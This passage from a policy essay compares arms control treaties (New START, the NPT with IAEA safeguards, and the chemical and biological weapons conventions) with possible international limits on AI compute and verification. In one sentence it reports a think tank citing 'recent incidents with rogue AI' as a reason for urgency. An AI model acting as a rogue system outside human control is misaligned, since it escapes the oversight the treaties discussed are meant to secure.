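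Both governments said they would still respect the ceilings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that US assessments found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The United States made that judgement using its own satellites and other sensors, without inspectors. But confidence fades as inspection data go out of date. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates would widen and commanders would "probably ask for more stuff".

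New START allowed only one extension, so it had to end in 2026. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the ceilings for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply. On the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. A week later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

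Those six months ended without a treaty. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the two governments were not in talks on the subject. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This agreement in principle set no ceiling.

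Either country could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 stored weapons onto bombers, starting within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. Both deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the federation considers a maximum build-up highly unlikely.

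### What equal limits on AI would require

An AI treaty on this model would need a unit of count that both sides accept. Chips resemble launchers under START I, because the parties could count each one at its full rated capacity regardless of use. Under a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents, 400,000 chips each equal to 2.5 H100s would reach the limit even if half of them were idle. Data centres are easier to see from space, but one may hold a hundred times as many chips as another. Training runs are most closely tied to the danger, but like a missile's range they cannot be seen from outside, so checking them would require much more access.

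The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, rejects the whole approach. NIPP (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that arms control was never designed to handle competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. A cap on chips would indeed restrict hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories.

Bombers offer a partial precedent because they can carry conventional as well as nuclear weapons. New START did not count conventional bombers if they were visibly different from nuclear ones of the same type, and it normally required separate bases for the two. An AI treaty could similarly exempt data centres that run finished models but cannot train large new ones. This would raise the same dispute as the submarine tubes, however, because a rival would want proof that the owner could not quickly convert the site back.

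The treaty would also need a baseline count of each side's AI chips. American monitors watched missiles leave the Votkinsk factory for two decades, but no rival's monitors have watched the factories that made today's AI chips. Ownership of chips is also less clear than ownership of missiles. Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or uses remotely. A Chinese company might rent an American firm's chips in a third country, and the treaty would have to say which country's ceiling those chips count against. Chinese officials would also have to declare smuggled chips, which they would be unlikely to do without a promise that the United States would not seize the chips or punish the buyers.

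A common ceiling is harder to set when the parties are unequal. Suppose one country has 10 units of compute and the other has 2. A ceiling of 10 would stop the leader but let the laggard grow fivefold, while a ceiling of 2 would make the leader scrap four-fifths of its chips. A freeze at current levels would preserve the leader's advantage for as long as the treaty lasts. In practice, the laggard would need something in exchange for accepting one, such as access to the leader's models or a share of the profits.

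Finally, the parties would need a commission that works faster than New START's. At the rate cited by Ho and colleagues, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by about 44% in the six months between meetings. If the commission could revise definitions but not ceilings, the ceilings would soon be obsolete. Requiring consensus is another weakness, because a party that benefits from delay can refuse to meet, as Russia did after October 2021. One remedy is a ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule unless both parties agree to change it, so that a boycott would not loosen the treaty.

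### Do rivals have to be equals first?

McGuire, who later led work on AI policy towards China in President Biden's National Security Council, thinks the inequality rules out an agreement for now. He argues that in every bilateral treaty on strategic arms, either the parties were already at overall parity or one of them had concluded that it could not win and preferred to lock in a disadvantage. START I and New START set identical ceilings for two comparable arsenals. SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, froze a Soviet lead in missiles in 1972 but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. McGuire's main example of concession is the INF Treaty, in which the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided that it could no longer afford the race.

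McGuire estimates that American AI laboratories are six months to a year ahead of China's and says China still believes it can overtake them. He therefore thinks the United States should first convince China that it cannot catch up. Mahmood says American policymakers favour a specific version of this plan, which is to extend the lead to as much as two years by closing loopholes in export controls. He estimates China's own production of AI compute at about 4% of the American level. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, also favours defending the American lead.

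China's position on nuclear weapons gives the argument from parity some support. On the day New START expired, its foreign ministry refused to join disarmament talks because China's arsenal was "by no means at the same level" as the American and Russian ones. The race model in the first section also partly supports McGuire. In that model, the laggard sprinted because its extra chance of winning was worth more than the 2 points it lost to the danger. If a wider lead meant that sprinting raised its chance of winning only from 5% to 15%, it would gain 0.8 points, less than the 2 it would lose, and would do better to stop. But it would have to believe those numbers, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues even a distant laggard keeps racing.

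McGuire's historical rule is also hard to disprove, because when two unequal states sign a treaty, an analyst can usually say afterwards that their advantages balanced out or that the weaker one had given up. The record also covers only one pair of rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 falls outside the rule because five states signed it, but it limited Japan to 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. Japan had not abandoned its ambitions, and it accepted the lower limit partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. An unequal bargain was therefore possible, although Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

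Even on McGuire's reading, most of the Cold War treaties came after the weaker side had caught up. The United States had far more long-range missiles in the early 1960s, and the first limits followed a huge Soviet build-up. Widening the American lead in AI would move the two countries away from parity, leaving concession by the weaker side as the only route to a treaty. Soviet concessions took four decades of Cold War and a change of leadership. Tighter export controls might lead Beijing to spend more on its own chips instead of conceding. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose threatening to throttle China's progress to obtain an agreement that slows both countries.

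Delay is also dangerous. If unrestrained racing carried a 5% risk of disaster each year, spending two years building a lead before negotiating would add a risk of almost 10%. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September 2026 talks that recent incidents with rogue AI made it urgent to discuss slowing development, even though no treaty was likely. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a narrower first step, extending the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

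Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, because the dialogue would then depend on mutual limits. The objection is sound for sharing warnings and safety tests, which do not require equal strength. McGuire also supports such sharing, so he and his critics disagree mainly about when to negotiate limits. Technical work on what to count could begin before either side is ready to accept a ceiling. Without that work, a later political agreement would have no numbers to put in the treaty.

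## Preventing spread: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The strategic arms treaties limited the arsenals of two rivals, while a non-proliferation agreement is meant to keep more countries from acquiring the weapons. The main one is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It treats its members unequally, recognising five as nuclear powers and forbidding the weapons to all the others.

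### The bargain, article by article

Under Article IX, a state counts as a nuclear power if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other state must join as a non-nuclear member, even if it has since built nuclear weapons.

| Article | Who has the duty or right | Content |
|---|---|---|
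| I | Nuclear powers | Give nobody nuclear weapons or help in making them |
| II | Other members | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Other members | Accept IAEA checks on all nuclear material |
| III | All exporters | Supply other states with nuclear material and equipment only under those checks |
| IV | All | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and should share equipment and knowledge for it |
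| VI | All, chiefly the nuclear powers | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |
| X | All | May leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests |

The remaining articles cover peaceful nuclear explosions (an idea governments have dropped), regional nuclear-free zones, and procedures for amending, reviewing and joining the treaty.

Many members read Article IV as giving them a right to enrich uranium. On that reading, a state can acquire most of what a bomb requires while obeying the treaty, then leave under Article X. Article VI is also weak, since it sets no deadline for disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers do not disarm.

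The treaty's record is nevertheless better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. These are the five recognised by the treaty, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without the bomb, but they also credit American and other alliances. Members also get evidence that their neighbours are not building a bomb either, a benefit that requires no sacrifice from the nuclear powers.

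### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations, and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

The IAEA's checks are called *safeguards*. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, they are meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A *significant quantity* is roughly enough material to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The *timeliness goal* for detection is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

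| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The basic method resembles a bank audit. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel begins a period with 200 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should hold 210 kg, but inspectors measure 204 kg. The missing 6 kg, which accountants call *material unaccounted for*, is three-quarters of a significant quantity.

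The gap might also be a measurement error, because nobody can weigh all the plutonium in pipes, powders and scrap exactly. If the combined measurements have a standard error of 2 kg, a plant with no plutonium missing would show a gap this large about once in 740 audits. With a standard error of 6 kg, it would show one about once in six audits, so inspectors would learn little from it. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg with a 5% false alarm rate, they need a standard error of about 2.4 kg or less. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

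Inspectors therefore take measurements more often at such plants and watch the material between audits. They put a numbered seal on a container they have measured, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record anyone moving fuel. The IAEA calls this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*, and if inspectors lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

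### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at other sites that Iraq had not declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to make one weapon from the inspected fuel. The safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked only what the government had declared.

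The IAEA uncovered Iraq's programme only after the country had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere, which few governments would grant unless they had lost a war. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

The IAEA's main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear work, including research and equipment manufacture, and inspectors may visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, since a few particles of uranium can reveal how far it was enriched. By mid-2025, the IAEA had protocols in force with 144 states. In 2024, it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for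 only 75 of the 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### North Korea and the power to punish

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Separating plutonium removes the element americium, which slowly builds up in it again, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations. American satellite photographs also showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared.

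In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect those sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply. The United States then negotiated directly, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days after the test.

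The inspectors had caught a false declaration of a few grams to kilograms within months. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that what happens after such a discovery depends on what the major powers want.

### Iran: a good account that went out of date

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. PBS News reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its work has always been peaceful. After several rounds of UN sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to cap its enrichment at 3.67% and accept more intrusive inspections. Analysts estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

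The United States withdrew from the 2015 deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment installed under the deal, and the IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges for enriching uranium Iran has made.

Inspectors could still account for almost all of the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock, and those 8 kg held less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

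On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but the UN sanctions returned that month. Iran cancelled the procedures in November after the board demanded a full account of its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

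Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency's timeliness goal for checking highly enriched uranium is one month, but by then inspectors had not checked Iran's for seventeen months. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never seen, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

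Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA replies that no member may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency has the better legal case, but Iran has an obvious reason not to reveal where its surviving uranium is, because the countries that attacked it read the agency's reports. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also left inspectors unable to account for the uranium Iran had spent years enriching.

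The IAEA's board has done little beyond issuing statements. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, which passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, restated its finding of a breach but left open when it would formally report that finding to the Security Council. A report might achieve little anyway. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, notes that the council's earlier sanctions are already back in force. Russia or China could veto new ones.

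### The failed review of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies.

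This time the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The sentence only repeated what Article II already requires of Iran, so the dispute was about singling out one member.

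Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five powers, despite their other disputes, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations lists other deletions, including a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a conference document, and the next review is due in 2031. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that if the nuclear powers neglect Article VI, they should not assume other states will keep their own commitments.

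### What an "IAEA for AI" would count

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general were among those who suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a body, an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor whether companies and data centres met them, and spread the benefits of AI. It also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would serve the same purpose as Article III. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

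Advanced chips would therefore take the place of fissile material. Belfield estimates that they make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect ordinary computing. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A register of chips could begin with reports from six firms. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state could not stockpile them for long and then ignore the rules.

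Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, since inspectors can count them exactly. Setting a significant quantity would be harder, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink in the same way. Belfield notes that several governments have used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, a secret run of that size lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s. If better algorithms halved the computation required each year, about 3,600 would be enough three years later.

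A timeliness goal would depend on how long the training run takes. If training a model on diverted chips took 100 days, monthly checks would leave at least two months to respond. Monthly checks would do little against the theft of a finished model, because the thief could be running the copy elsewhere the same day.

The NPT used a cutoff date to decide which states it would recognise as nuclear powers. In Belfield's scheme, any state could qualify by meeting the standards, and a state that lost its status could regain it. The chip-producing states would have to accept the same standards, whereas the NPT exempts the military programmes of the five nuclear powers from inspection. States that complied would receive chips, help with skills and computing infrastructure, and a say in joint projects for public purposes.

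Enforcement would also differ because, without a Security Council vote, suppliers could stop shipping chips to a state that cheated. That would be a serious penalty for a state that imports its chips, but it would not be effective against the United States, whose companies design most of them. Belfield also expected the agency to grow out of national rules, including an American order on reporting large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

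### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Belfield's agreement relies on a group of suppliers that can withhold what they supply. Stafford and Trager instead examine a bargain that two rivals could keep without an outside enforcer. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. In their model, both sides accumulate knowledge over time, and the first to reach transformative AI wins a large prize. New technologies also carry a risk of harming everyone.

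Paying the laggard to stop would not work, even though it seems simpler than sharing knowledge. Suppose the leader has 10 units of knowledge and the laggard has 8. If the laggard stops in return for ongoing payments, the leader may reach 20 while the laggard remains at 8. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, because the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard might be at 17 when the leader reaches 20. The leader then has a reason to keep its promise, because the laggard could resume the race if the leader broke it.

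Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is high, rivals can strike this bargain and avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard is far behind, the leader has too little reason to share. This counts against McGuire's advice, described in the previous section, to widen the American lead before negotiating, since a wider lead could leave the United States with no need for a deal. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but the basic model assumes that both sides can measure research progress in common units, which no government can yet do.

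It is hard to find knowledge that is both valuable and safe to share. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In AI, a training method that improves a medical model will often improve one that attacks computer networks. A leader could reduce the danger by offering access to finished models on its own servers. But this would have the same weakness as cash payments, because the leader could switch off access at any time and the laggard would have learned too little to resume the race.

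### Could inspectors see a forbidden AI project?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the comparison fails because nuclear material leaves physical traces, while AI is essentially software. Inspectors can find tiny particles of uranium, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials. AI is general-purpose, and anyone can copy a published model. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training one. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 might use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a large city.

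Belfield is right that a project of that size would be hard to hide, but finding it would not reveal its purpose. Inspectors could use the americium in North Korea's plutonium to learn what its scientists had done years earlier. A chip keeps no comparable trace of past calculations, and a data centre may draw similar power whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. An AI agency would therefore need records made while the chips were running, and a later section examines how inspectors might obtain them. Iraq's example also shows the danger of relying on declared sites, particularly if better algorithms allow dangerous training at smaller sites.

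Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Belfield's answer is to start with shared tests of advanced models, which would produce evidence that governments could judge for themselves. This order seems sensible because states are unlikely to admit inspectors to guard against a danger they do not believe in.

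### Would excluded states see a cartel?

A club of chip suppliers that decides who may train advanced AI would draw the same complaint that non-nuclear states make about the NPT. Belfield concedes this and expects objections from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The reply is that American export controls already restrict chips, and the agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. This reply would be more convincing if importers helped to write the standards and if inspectors failed any of the suppliers' own laboratories that fell short of them.

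China would be the hardest country to bring in. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of the rivalry between China and the United States, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The NPT also began without China, which joined only in 1992, but the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power from the start. Belfield's agreement would offer China chips only if it accepted standards its rivals had written.

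Mahmood's account of China's computing power also makes Belfield's 2024 judgement that chip smuggling was relatively small look out of date. An agreement that excluded China might still slow the spread of advanced AI to other countries, but it would not restrain the main race, and American laboratories would have a strong argument for ignoring its limits.

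## Complete bans: the chemical and biological weapons conventions

A complete ban requires every member to give up the weapon and promise never to build it, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. Both cover materials that also have peaceful uses, but only the CWC has inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 member states.

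### A ban defined by purpose

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons by purpose, because no government could ban every poisonous chemical. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War but also disinfects drinking water. Under this rule, known as the *general purpose criterion*, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

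The criterion covers a newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if it is on no official list. Because the criterion also refers to quantities, outsiders can treat the amount of a chemical held as some evidence of intent. A waterworks has an obvious use for several tonnes of chlorine, but an army base with no water to treat would need to explain why it had the same amount.

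Inspectors need a more definite criterion than a chemical's purpose to decide which factories to visit, so the treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called *schedules*.

| Group | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | A state may hold up to 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | Inspections of plants handling more than 10 tonnes a year, at 48 hours' notice |
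| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, for plastics | Inspections of plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, at five days' notice |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Inspections of plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, at five days' notice |

The schedules determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the ban also covers the use of unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, as weapons.

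A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. After that, it reports on its chemical industry every year. In a typical year, inspectors make more than 200 visits to industrial sites, where they compare records with equipment and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Officials of the host country escort them. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information.

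### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspectors visit only declared plants. If a member suspects a secret one, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accuser sends the OPCW the site's coordinates and its reasons for concern, and the OPCW must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The accused state cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues explain that the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, or 31 votes, within 12 hours.

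Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so up to five days can pass between notice and entry.

Once inside, the inspectors work under *managed access*, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for listed chemicals. The host may limit how many rooms the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. If a site had 40 rooms, with forbidden work in two of them, inspectors who chose ten at random would have a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two. The host must still make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed off is innocent, for instance by lifting part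 of a cover.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state might use the five days to remove evidence. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent. The accused state could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military sites. In 2021, 45 states sent Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent instead of requesting an inspection. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

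### The stockpiles that states declared

The chemical convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total and destroyed them while OPCW inspectors watched. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. It was late partly because communities near the depots objected to burning the agents.

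Inspectors gave each side evidence that the other was disarming. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, had already decided they could do without chemical weapons. In 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, they agreed to stop making them and to destroy most of what they had.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Foreign ships then carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country for destruction.

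Syria's declaration left out part of its chemical arsenal. Inspectors found gaps in it from 2014 onwards and could never confirm it. Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syrian government forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and that a chlorine attack on Douma followed in 2018.

In 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three other attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, which Asharq Al-Awsat lists as voting, standing for election to the Executive Council and holding office in the organisation. It was the first such penalty for any member, according to Newsday (2026), but a government that was gassing its own citizens could easily bear it. Wasil notes that tougher measures needed the UN Security Council, where Russia protected Syria with its veto.

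The answers came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's new government says it has arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records that in June Syria declared another production plant, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

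The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, although potentially large quantities of agents and munitions were still undeclared or unverified. It cited a "change in circumstances" (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Rewarding cooperation before the work was complete was sensible because the new government had inherited the weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a fully accurate declaration.

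The inspectors had asked the right questions for a decade but could not make Assad's government answer them. Iraq's nuclear programme had similarly become known only after the country lost a war.

Major powers are even harder to hold to account. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia had by then lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election, but that the OPCW still opened no official inspection, calling the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". The OPCW later confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained a riot-control agent, which the treaty forbids in warfare, but it had no mandate to say who had used it.

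### A biological ban without inspectors

The BWC also defines its ban by purpose. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a bomb. The treaty has no schedules and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation may consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. When Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

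Since 1987 members have also agreed to report each April on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the reports, and in many years fewer than half the members have sent one. The treaty's support unit had three full-time staff in 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues, while the OPCW employs several hundred people.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the BWC and broke it almost at once. From 1973 it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, under cover of civilian research. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and made large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some for long-range missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the treaty gave other members no way to inspect the plant.

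Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior official, left for the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, though President Nixon had ended the US programme in 1969. A tour of American sites in 1991 changed his mind. Inspections might therefore have reduced the Soviet motive for cheating as well as the opportunity.

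### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

After the Cold War, BWC members tried to add inspections. A group of experts studied possible methods from 1991, and negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said a state violating the treaty could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also feared that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own biodefence work.

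Fixing either problem would have made the other worse, because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat would also have revealed more secrets. This trade-off is unusually severe in biology, because a visitor who leaves a laboratory with a few cells of a valuable microbe can grow as many more as he likes.

Members resumed talks on compliance in 2022 by setting up a working group whose subjects include verification. The group decides by consensus, and at the end of 2024 it failed to agree on a package of first steps. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using AI for verification. The treaty still has no inspectors more than fifty years after it took effect, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

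### How much difference did inspectors make?

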